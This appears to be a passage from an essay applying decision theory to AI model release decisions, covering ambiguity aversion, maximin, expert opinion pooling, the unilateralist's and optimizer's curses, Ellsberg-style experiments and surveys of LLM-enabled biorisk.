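An individual may be free to avoid unknown odds simply because they dislike them, but this is less clearly acceptable for a regulator, or for a developer whose model could harm strangers. An attack does its victims the same harm whether or not its probability was well measured. A government that makes many unrelated decisions can also expect its overestimates and underestimates to partly cancel out, so if it avoids every ambiguous risk, it will lose benefits on average. This argument is weaker for AI releases,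 because one mistaken assumption about attackers could affect the risk estimates for all of them.

Farber argues that ambiguity aversion may be irrational in a laboratory but reasonable in practice. When two models have completely different implications, we probably do not understand the situation, and the truth may lie outside both models. This is a good reason for caution, but expected utility can account for it. Suppose the developer thinks both of its estimates might be wrong and the misuse probability could be 5%, which would make release worth −49. A credence of about 0.22% in this third possibility is enough to change the decision.

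The better argument for ambiguity aversion in public decisions is that citizens may want it. An agency could then take the credences from experts and the degree of caution from elected officials. The smooth model makes this possible in principle. The agency would still have to apply the same caution to withholding as to release. If withholding a defensive tool might leave hospitals exposed to attacks with an expected loss of 8, a maxmin regulator would release the model, because the worst-case expected value is −7 for release and −8 for withholding.

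Shrader-Frechette (1989), in *Risk Assessment and Uncertainty*, compares two 1977 risk assessments of nuclear power, one by the Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation and the other by the Union of Concerned Scientists. They agreed on the probabilities and consequences of accidents, but the first recommended using nuclear fission to generate electricity and the second recommended against it. Shrader-Frechette attributes the disagreement to different rules for evaluating risk. The Ford-Mitre study chose the option with the highest expected utility, and the Union of Concerned Scientists did not.

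Ambiguity aversion alone would not explain this disagreement if both studies accepted the same single probabilities, because maxmin expected utility and the smooth model would then rank the options as expected utility does. The Union of Concerned Scientists would have needed a rule such as Buchak's, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. Two groups can also agree on the effects of an accident but disagree about how bad they would be. Whatever the explanation, better data on accidents would not have settled the argument.

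### When regulators may use maximin

Regulators often discuss a cruder rule, maximin, which compares the worst possible outcomes and ignores probabilities. In the running example, maximin assigns release a value of −999, however small the misuse probability. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term flaw that the trials missed. Under maximin, the regulator must reject the drug. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would not require this, because it reduces to maximizing expected utility when the set of probabilities contains only 0.001%.

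The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended maximin in limited circumstances. Farber describes several versions of Sunstein's precautionary principle for catastrophes, ranging from taking unlikely disasters into account to trying to eliminate the worst case. Sunstein's more recent argument concerns Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

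Sunstein's case for maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, builds on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above a secure minimum, and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. If a regulator would lose almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, the case for maximin is trivial. Sunstein therefore argues that maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse under one option than under the other and the regulator would lose little by avoiding it.

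Suppose a developer knows only that release is worth either +0.9 or −7. Withholding gives up at most 0.9 to avoid a possible loss of 7, so maximin looks reasonable. If the benefit of release were 7 instead of 1, the two values would be +6.9 and −1, and maximin would be hard to justify.

Sunstein accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. Regulators can often put bounds on a probability, and sometimes the bounds are enough to decide. For instance, if the misuse probability is between 0.01% and 0.08%, release is worthwhile throughout the range. Sunstein also warns that a society that paid to eliminate every potential catastrophe might have nothing left to prevent a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. As a milder precaution, some AI companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

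Phillips-Robins denies that regulators ever face a choice without probabilities, because any choice, including doing nothing, amounts to a bet on how likely the harm is. Defenders of maximin usually limit it to threats above some threshold of plausibility, but Phillips-Robins replies that setting the threshold requires numbers, which the regulator could use for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein replies to the first argument that we can also infer probabilities from a Labrador's choices, and that this doesn't show that anyone should rely on them.

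Both have a point. A choice to release implies only that the misuse probability is below the break-even probability, and the person choosing may have no good evidence for that. The threshold argument is harder to answer, because a regulator who can say that a threat is plausible enough to count has already made a rough judgment of its probability, and could use that judgment to decide how much precaution is justified.

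### Proposals for US cost-benefit guidance

The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 is guidance for federal agencies on how to analyse proposed regulations. It would apply to a federal rule on AI releases, but not to a company's own release decision. The 2003 version advised agencies that could not quantify a risk to present several plausible scenarios and to consider doing more research before making a rule. Farber criticised it for not explaining how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

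In September 2022, Farber and Phillips-Robins each proposed changes to deal with catastrophic risks. Farber wanted the circular to refer agencies to techniques such as α-maxmin and robust decision making. In robust decision making, analysts test a policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find where it fails and revise it. They look for a policy that does reasonably well across many futures rather than the best policy for one forecast.

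Phillips-Robins wanted to keep quantified cost-benefit analysis and rejected the precautionary principle, under which regulators act against extreme threats even when the probability is unknown. But agencies would also have to make a convincing case in words, because fat tails and tiny probabilities of vast harm can dominate the calculation. A separate executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work, with experts' estimates of the probabilities and possible harm.

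OMB issued a revised Circular A-4 in November 2023, and it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, but Cordes (2026), who had reviewed the draft for OMB, dates the rescission to January 2025. Agencies therefore went back to the guidance that Farber and Phillips-Robins had wanted to change, which directs them to describe scenarios but gives no rule for choosing between policies when the best policy depends on the scenario.

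## Disagreeing experts and independent developers

A developer who asks two equally trusted experts for the misuse probability may get 0.01% from one and 0.8% from the other. These are the two possible values in the running example, but the developer no longer has credences of 90% and 10% to average them with. The developer can't calculate a mean until someone chooses a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one.

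Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average, which is 0.405% with equal weights. Release is then worth 1 − 4.05 = −3.05, so the developer should withhold the model. Geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds of misuse, which are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 124. The result is about 1 to 1,113, a probability of 0.09%. That is just below the break-even probability of 0.1%, so the developer should release the model.

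With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the two rules are

linear: p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

geometric: p/(1 − p) = Π (pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))^(wᵢ).

Giving the experts unequal weights would not reconcile the two pooling methods. Under linear pooling, the developer should withhold the model if the pessimist's weight is above 11.4%. Under geometric pooling, the threshold is about 52%.

### The case for linear pooling

Linear pooling gives the same result as averaging over which expert is right, using each expert's weight as the credence that they are right. It is mean-risk reduction applied to the experts' estimates.

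If every expert expects one option to be better than another, that option also has the higher expected value under the linear pool. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) reports a theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin that no other rule producing a single probability can guarantee this, even when the experts agree on how good each outcome is.

Geometric pooling can favour release even when every expert would withhold the model. Suppose two experts both put the misuse probability at 0.11%, which is high enough for each to withhold. One assigns 0.10% to a biological attack and 0.01% to a cyberattack, and the other assigns the reverse. Pooling geometrically over three outcomes (biological attack, cyberattack and neither) gives each attack a probability of about 0.032%, for a total of 0.063%, which is low enough to favour release. If the developer had asked only whether any misuse would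 happen, the geometric pool would have been 0.11%.

Linear pooling can create a correlation that no expert believes in. Suppose each of the two original experts gives the same figure as before for each of two models, and both consider the two risks independent. The linear pool makes misuse of both models about twice as likely as the product of the pooled probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew count this as a fault, since a group that still treats the risks as independent can accept bets that lose money whatever happens. But if the doubt is over which expert to believe, the correlation is correct, because misuse of one model is evidence about the other, just as one nuclear plant's failure was evidence about the others in Howard's analysis.

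### The case for geometric pooling

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after someone pools their probabilities. If both experts learn that a hostile group is testing the model, and agree that this is 100 times as likely if misuse is coming as if it is not, the pooled odds of misuse rise by a factor of 100 in either order.

| | Optimist | Pessimist | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
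|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.405% | 0.09% |
| After the news, if the experts update first | 0.99% | 44.6% | 22.8% | 8.2% |
| After the news, if the developer pools first | – | – | 28.9% | 8.2% |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that if a pooled opinion depends on when the panel receives news, someone who controls that timing can manipulate the result. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls the failure to update properly "a death penalty for the averaging rule".

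Elkin and Pettigrew think this is too harsh, because news can also be evidence about which expert to trust. If each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability that expert gave the news, linear pooling gives the same answer whether pooling or updating comes first. In the table, the pessimist had given the news a higher probability, so the pessimist's weight should rise from 50% to about 64%, which raises the pool of the updated probabilities to 28.9%.

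The same adjustment could favour release. Suppose the experts gave different probabilities that a trial would go smoothly, and it did. If neither expert then changes their misuse probability, the developer should release the model only if the optimist's probability of a smooth trial was at least 7.8 times the pessimist's.

### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when experts interpret the same information differently. If each expert has private information, both linear and geometric pooling can lose some of it. For example, suppose two experts start at 0.1%, and each then finds separate evidence that raises their own estimate to 0.8%. Both rules give 0.8%, although the two findings together justify about 6%.

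In such cases Dietrich and List use multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and corrects for their common starting point. For two experts, the developer multiplies their odds and divides by the odds they both started from. If the experts who now say 0.01% and 0.8% both started at 0.1%, the result is 0.08%, and the developer should release the model. If they both started at 0.05%, the result is 0.16%, and the developer should withhold it. The developer therefore needs to ask what the experts believed before they saw their evidence, and how much of that evidence overlaps.

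It also matters whether the experts report a single probability or a second-order distribution. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. One then sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 in a different 100. The geometric pool of their distributions is what either would have believed after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. It has the right centre, but it counts the 200 tosses as only 100.

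Pettigrew and Weisberg show that, for a common family of starting beliefs and samples of equal size, pooling experts' distributions geometrically gives the same prediction as pooling their predictions linearly. Suppose one expert has studied 1,000 comparable releases and found no misuse, while another has studied a different 1,000 and found eight cases. If both started by treating every misuse probability as equally likely, their means are now 0.10% and 0.90%. The geometric pool of their distributions has a mean of 0.50%, which is also the linear pool of their means, but the geometric pool of their means is 0.30%. Replacing each expert's distribution with its mean does not change the pooled mean under linear pooling, but it can under geometric pooling.

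A developer could instead treat the experts' opinions as data and update on them by Bayes' rule. This requires knowing how likely each expert was to give each answer. In *Support for geometric pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart identify conditions under which this method and geometric pooling agree, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

For a single release decision, linear pooling is usually the better default, since the developer is asking how likely each expert is to be right. Geometric pooling is also easily swayed by one overconfident optimist. If the optimist had said 1 in 1 billion, the geometric pool would fall to about 1 in 350,000, while the linear pool would stay at 0.4%. Linear pooling is more easily swayed by an alarmist, and one among 20 experts can raise the pool to 0.5% by saying 10%. The developer should then examine that expert's reasons, as with any fat tail that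 supplies most of the mean.

### Boards that disagree about values as well

Board members may disagree about how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film that could be a nature documentary or a heist. Each gives 75% to the kind he would enjoy, which he values at 3, and 25% to the kind he would hate, which he values at −5. Going is therefore worth 1 to each, and staying at home is worth 0. But the linear pool of their probabilities gives each kind of film 50%, which makes going worth −1 by either man's values. A board could likewise vote unanimously for release even though the pooled probabilities make release worse than withholding by every member's values.

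No rule for pooling the judgments of disagreeing experts works in general. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group of expected-utility maximisers with the same beliefs can act as a single maximiser if the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Hylland and Zeckhauser, Seidenfeld and colleagues, and Mongin later showed that a group whose members' beliefs differ cannot do this if it must respect unanimous preferences and no member is a dictator.

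Suppose one director cares only about jobs and puts the misuse probability at 0.01%, while another cares only about lives and puts it at 0.8%. The second director is indifferent to choices that affect only jobs, so the board should use 0.01% for those and, by the same reasoning, 0.8% for choices that affect only lives. But an expected-utility maximiser cannot assign both probabilities to the same event.

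Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues argued in 2004 that a group should have to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also share the same beliefs about the events that matter to the choice. Under this rule, the group can combine beliefs and utilities separately, each by a linear formula. A board could follow this approach by agreeing on the benefit B and the harm D before pooling the experts' probabilities.

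Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, show that this solution does not extend to ambiguity-averse members. Suppose two people follow maxmin expected utility and consider every probability of misuse possible. One values outcome x at 0 and y at 1, and the other values them the other way round. If the group weights the two people equally, it values both x and y at one half. An act leads to x if misuse happens and to y if it does not. Each person's worst case is 0, so each values the act at 0, and the weighted sum is also 0. But a group that follows maxmin must value the act at one half, because both of its outcomes are worth that much to the group.

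The two people in this example have identical sets of probabilities, so differing beliefs do not cause the problem. Gajdos and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a group can give weight to more than one member only if those members are neutral towards uncertainty. Otherwise, one member's preferences must determine the group's. The proof assumes that the group follows the same general kind of rule as its members, and Gajdos and colleagues suggest relaxing such assumptions to avoid this result.

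### The unilateralist's curse

If the two experts ran separate companies with the same model, no pooling rule would affect whether the weights were released. The optimist would value release at +0.9 and publish them, whatever the pessimist did.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N developers wants to do what is best for everyone. The true value of release is V, but each developer sees only an estimate, which is V plus a random error, and releases the model if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one developer releases is

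1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1 and the developers' errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single developer then releases the model 16% of the time, but at least one of ten does so 82% of the time.

| Standard deviation of errors | One developer | Five developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| 2 | 31% | 84% | 98% |

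The average estimate is −1 in every row. Wider errors make a harmful release more likely because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Each developer can therefore use the mean estimate to decide whether to release, but a regulator cannot predict from the mean alone whether any of them will.

Developers who use the same tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a release by at least one of them less likely than if their errors were independent. With ten developers, the chance drops from 82% to about 54% when a shared error accounts for half the variance. But developers who keep reconsidering have more chances to make an irreversible mistake.

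Bostrom and colleagues cite Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them, but it took only one person to do so, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In a more ambiguous case, the magazine the *Progressive* worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was doing more harm. The governments thought to know the mechanism had all chosen to keep it secret.

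### Remedies and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. Developers could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This takes time, requires them to know who else has a similar model, and may spread the dangerous information they are trying to contain. They may still disagree afterwards.

A developer can instead raise its own threshold without talking to anyone. Bidders in an auction do something similar when they bid less than their estimate, because the winner is likely to be the person who overestimated the most. The developer should ask what release would be worth if all the others had decided against it. If the true values of possible releases and the errors in developers' estimates both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and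 1 for four. With four developers and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance of release from 50% to 9%. It also blocks some good releases, as the chance of release falls from almost 100% to 94% when the true value is +1.

To set this threshold, developers must know roughly how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, since those who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. This is true in the model, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

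Developers could also defer to one decision-maker or hold a vote. The table assumes five developers and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Who decides | Chance of release if the true value is −1 | Chance of release if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| Any one developer can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

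The last row shows the opposite failure. When everyone must agree, the most pessimistic developer decides, and a group of ten would approve a good release only 18% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A law requiring several agencies to approve every model could have the same effect.

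A majority vote does best overall in the table, but someone must decide who votes. If only those able to release the model can vote, this excludes the people it could harm and the developers who chose not to build it because they thought it too dangerous. A participant may also ignore the result. National laws have a similar weakness, because the most permissive country may allow what all the others forbid.

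Biologists have coordinated at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the research.

Conformity can also suppress valuable dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. The critique *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that past societies may, for other reasons, have discouraged independent action too much. The case for conformity is therefore stronger where developers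 face few existing restraints and cannot reverse a release.

### The optimizer's curse

A developer acting alone faces a similar problem when it compares several options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high.

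Suppose three forms of release are each worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a developer who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. This disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better. When the true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, instead of the 0.22 in their original paper. The developer would still choose the best option 73% of the time.

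Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the choice itself need not be bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the highest one may still identify the best option, although it overstates that option's value. The overstatement can still cause a mistake if the developer compares the estimate with a fixed cost, such as the price of safeguards.

When some estimates are less reliable than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, which adjusts the noisiest estimates the most. Suppose a developer estimates that a hosted service is worth 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5, and that publishing the weights is worth 1.5, with a standard error of 2. If its prior for both has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted values are 0.8 for the service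 and 0.3 for the weights. The developer should offer the service, even though publishing the weights had the higher initial estimate.

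## Experiments on choices with uncertain probabilities

In experiments, most people do not treat an uncertain probability as equivalent to its mean. When two bets have the same average chance of winning, people usually prefer the one whose odds they know, and in several studies they valued the bet with unknown odds about a fifth less. Economists disagree about whether this is a mistake in arithmetic or a considered dislike of unknown odds. A board that feels uneasy about a poorly measured misuse probability should correct any such mistake before it votes, but it might reasonably give weight to a considered preference.

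### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard test in 1961, using two urns like those in Baron's argument. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and win a prize if you are right. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather the ball came from the 50–50 urn.

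No single probability can explain both choices. Let p be a person's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If they would rather bet on red from the 50–50 urn, p must be below 0.5. If they would also rather bet on black from the 50–50 urn, 1 − p must be below 0.5, so p must be above 0.5. A second-order distribution over p cannot explain the choices if the person reduces it to its mean, because the mean is itself a single probability. Risk aversion cannot explain them either, because every bet leads to the same prize or to nothing.

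Ellsberg's other test uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added as a winning color to each, so anyone who prefers red to black and follows Savage's sure-thing principle would also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

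### Halevy's four urns

To reduce the unknown urn to a single probability of winning, a person has to assign a credence to each possible mixture, multiply it by the chance of winning with that mixture, and add the results. Someone who has trouble with the multiplication should also have trouble with a two-stage lottery whose odds are all known. Halevy (2007) tested this prediction in *Ellsberg Revisited*, using four urns of ten balls each.

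| Urn | Contents | Average price of a $2 bet | Average price of a $20 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five red and five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown mixture | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

A bet on urn 1, 3 or 4 has an even chance of winning. Participants chose a colour for each urn and stated the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer then drew a random offer, and participants sold the bet for that amount if it was above their stated price. This gave them a reason to state what the bet was worth to them. At the University of British Columbia, 104 participants played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another 38 played for 20.

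Only 23 of the 142 participants gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price, as reduction requires, and 22 of them also gave the unknown urn that price. Among the 119 who did not reduce, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from urn 1. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce compound lotteries was "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox".

The link may be somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. Much of it comes from seventeen people who priced every bet at exactly half the prize, although it remains when they are excluded. The price of urn 1 also enters both measures, so someone who misjudges that one price will appear both to fail at reduction and to care about ambiguity.

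People also differed in how they failed to reduce two-stage bets to single probabilities. Halevy put 58 participants in a group whose prices mostly rose or fell with the spread of the possible mixtures, from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4. Another 58 gave urns 1 and 4 similar prices but priced urn 3 differently. A single random draw settles a bet on urn 1 or urn 4, while a bet on urn 3 requires two. The division is approximate, because 47 people fitted neither pattern exactly and Halevy assigned them by the size of their price differences.

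### A weaker link in later experiments

Dean and Ortoleva (2015), in *Is it All Connected?*, again found that, among 190 laboratory subjects, those who disliked ambiguity also tended to dislike compound lotteries. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a weaker connection. They offered 115 students in Paris bets with a €50 prize, using urns similar to Halevy's and one more two-stage lottery. Of the 17 students who reduced all the lotteries, four still disliked the unknown urn. Of the 30 who were neutral towards the unknown urn, 17 failed to reduce.

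All four of the students who reduced compound lotteries but disliked ambiguity came from an elite engineering school. This is a small group, but the wider comparison also suggests that poor arithmetic is not the whole explanation. About 15% of both engineers and other students reduced compound lotteries, and 20% of engineers were neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 37.5% of the others.

In a separate study of 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues varied the chance of winning. The table shows how much less, on average, students valued a two-stage lottery than a simple one with the same overall odds.

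| Chance of winning €50 | Average reduction in value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | €0.36 |
| 1 in 2 | €1.20 |
| 11 in 12 | €2.23 |

This suggests that experiments with even odds may be a poor guide to other probabilities. A release with a small misuse probability is very likely to go well, and these students disliked two-stage lotteries most when the chance of winning was very high. But their worst outcome was winning nothing, and the increase in dislike was clear only among those who saw the two-stage lotteries before the simple ones.

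### Climate negotiators and actuaries

The closest evidence on policymakers comes from *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, for which Berger and Bosetti interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. Forty-three were negotiators, and most of the rest represented campaign groups or worked in research.

Each participant compared three urns with one that held 50 red and 50 black balls, and could say that they were indifferent. A coin flip would decide whether the first urn was all red or all black. The second held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. For the third, one expert said that all the balls were red, and an equally reputable expert said that they were all black. A correct bet paid €50.

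| Alternative to the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 24 | 41 | 15 |
| Disagreeing experts | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Unknown mixture | 46 | 22 | 12 |

The coin-flip lottery is about as easy to reduce to a single probability as a two-stage lottery can be. Half the participants, 41 people, treated it as equal to the 50–50 urn, but 22 of them avoided the unknown mixture. Their aversion cannot come simply from an inability to combine two stages of known odds.

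The urn with the experts resembles the problem of a developer whose advisers disagree. Linear pooling with equal weights gives a probability of one half, the same as for the 50–50 urn, but about half the participants preferred the urn with known odds. Of those 41 people, 34 also avoided the unknown mixture. Choices about the unknown mixture were more closely linked to choices about the experts' urn than to choices about the coin flip.

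Berger and Bosetti repeated the experiment with 189 students in Milan and found a similar pattern. Of these students, 134 (about 71%) reduced the coin flip correctly, meaning they were indifferent between the coin-flip urn and the 50–50 urn, but 93 of those 134 avoided the unknown mixture. Across all the students, 70% preferred the 50–50 urn to the unknown mixture. Among the climate participants, country of origin and quantitative training affected their choices about the coin flip but not about the unknown mixture.

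The conference results are still weak evidence about official decisions. Participants were volunteers betting on coloured balls, and only one in 50 would be selected to play for real money. Before that selection, an even chance of winning €50 was therefore worth only 50 cents on average. People might choose differently when negotiating a treaty than they do when so little is at stake.

In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 actuaries at a 2018 congress in Berlin with 125 students. Actuaries price uncertain risks for a living, so they should be less likely to make arithmetic mistakes. One in ten actuaries played for real money and could win €200, while every student had one choice paid out and could win €20.

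Students and actuaries both valued a bet on a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards about 19% less than a bet on a deck that was half red and half black. Another bet was a compound lottery with known odds, in which the deck was equally likely to be 25% or 75% red. Students valued this about 14% less than the half-and-half bet, but actuaries only about 2% less. Across individuals, the correlation between dislike of the compound lottery and dislike of the unknown deck was 0.48 for students and 0.11 for actuaries. Professional skill thus seems to remove most of the aversion to compound lotteries without reducing ambiguity aversion.

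### Teaching people to reduce compound lotteries

Actuaries differ from students in many ways besides mathematical skill, including age and income. In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) therefore taught one group how to reduce a compound lottery and a control group the basics of a foreign language. They then measured both groups' attitudes to compound lotteries, Ellsberg urns and bets on the prices of foreign securities.

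The experiment could distinguish three explanations for the link that Halevy found:

- People may see an unknown urn as a compound lottery and dislike such lotteries even when they understand them. The lesson should then change neither attitude.
- They may see it as a compound lottery and dislike it because they cannot do the calculation. The lesson should then reduce both aversions.
- They may dislike unknown odds in themselves, and find a compound lottery ambiguous because they cannot work out its odds. The lesson should then reduce only the aversion to compound lotteries.

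The results fit the third explanation. In the group that had the lesson, aversion to compound lotteries almost disappeared, but aversion to ambiguity stayed high for both the urns and the securities. In the control group, the correlation between the two aversions was 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the type of compound lottery, which is about as high as the correlation between two measurements of the same attitude. In the group that had the lesson, the correlation was low and not statistically significant.

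An earlier result, however, suggests that most people do change their choices after learning to reduce compound lotteries. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, Halevy found in 2012 that only 20–30% of subjects still had a non-neutral attitude to ambiguity afterwards. The disagreement remains unresolved, but the experiment by Wu and colleagues is better evidence of a lesson's effect because it compares people who had the lesson with similar people who had a different one.

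However, a lesson in multiplication covers only half of mean-risk reduction, because a person who can multiply perfectly may still refuse to assign credences to the possible mixtures in an unknown urn. To test whether ambiguity aversion survives reflection, an experimenter would also have to explain why no single probability fits Ellsberg's choices, or show people Baron's coin-flip argument, and then let them choose again.

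### Mistake or reasonable caution

The best evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake is that it partly depends on how the experimenter presents the bets. Halevy cites a 1995 study by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky in which people valued bets with known and unknown odds about equally when they did not compare the two. A board might likewise accept an uncertain risk when it reviews one model alone, but reject the same risk when it also reviews a model whose risk is better measured, even though the second model does not seem to make the first more dangerous.

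Another possible cause is suspicion: a person may fear that the experimenter has filled the unknown urn to make them lose. This does not explain the results above very well, because participants in the main studies chose their own winning colours. Suspicion is justified for a model release, however, because attackers do look for weaknesses. A developer should account for this by raising its estimate of the mean misuse probability, and then does not need to penalise the spread as well.

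Another possible explanation is habit. Halevy and Feltkamp suggested in 2005 that everyday risks often come in bundles that share one unknown probability. If you must bet on the same colour twice, replacing the ball after the first draw, your chance of losing both bets is 25% with urn 1, 35% with urn 3 and 50% with urn 4. The expected number of wins is the same for all three, so a risk-averse person should prefer urn 1. They may go on preferring it out of habit when there is only one draw, although this reason no longer applies.

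Myers' example of repeated trials shows the same effect. The habit would mislead a developer who faces a single exposure, or many exposures in which only the first incident does damage.

A dislike of unknown odds explains the choices of the actuaries, and of the climate participants who handled the coin flip correctly, more plausibly than bad arithmetic does. This makes ambiguity aversion harder to dismiss as a miscalculation, but it does not show that the aversion is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that ambiguity-averse people may refuse free information, and this objection applies equally to people who calculate correctly.

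### From small bets to release decisions

None of these experiments involved a catastrophe or harm to strangers. Prizes ranged from a couple of dollars to €200, and most of the bets had even odds. Aydogan and colleagues note that people often prefer ambiguity when the event they are betting on is unlikely, so the effect can even reverse. The 19% discount therefore doesn't show how much a board should subtract from the value of a release.

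The method of payment can also hide ambiguity aversion. Many experimenters pay for only one randomly chosen decision. If someone bets on red from an unknown urn in one question and on black in another, they have an even chance of winning whatever the urn's mix, as with Baron's coin flip. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested for this with more than 400 subjects and found that about half of those who were ambiguity-averse treated their choices as a single problem. Experiments that pay this way may therefore count some ambiguity-averse people as neutral.

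Experiments with larger stakes and better payment methods would measure people's choices more accurately, but they could not settle what a developer ought to choose. Even if every official preferred known odds, that would not rebut the arguments for expected utility. A preference for known odds might matter to a regulator who thinks public decisions should reflect the public's attitude to risk, but the regulator would first have to separate that attitude from mistakes in people's choices.

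A board can make a rough check of its own. In the running example, its staff could describe the misuse probability as 0.089%, or as a 10% credence in 0.8% and a 90% credence in 0.01%. For a single release with no chance to learn more, expected utility treats these descriptions as equivalent. If members would approve the release under the first description but reject it under the second, the staff should show them the multiplication and ask again. Those who change their minds probably had trouble with the arithmetic. The others may dislike unknown odds or may doubt the credences, and the board should find out which before it votes.

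## Surveys and forecasts of misuse risk

Estimates of real misuse risks vary much more widely than the 0.01% and 0.8% in the running example. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters for the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A quarter gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more. The mean of such estimates is probably several times the median, but most surveys report only the median.

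### The 2025 biorisk survey

The main source of such estimates is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which examines how large language models (LLMs) might affect the use of biological weapons. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what LLMs could do by early 2026, and under further assumptions about safeguards.

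| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| LLMs match the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

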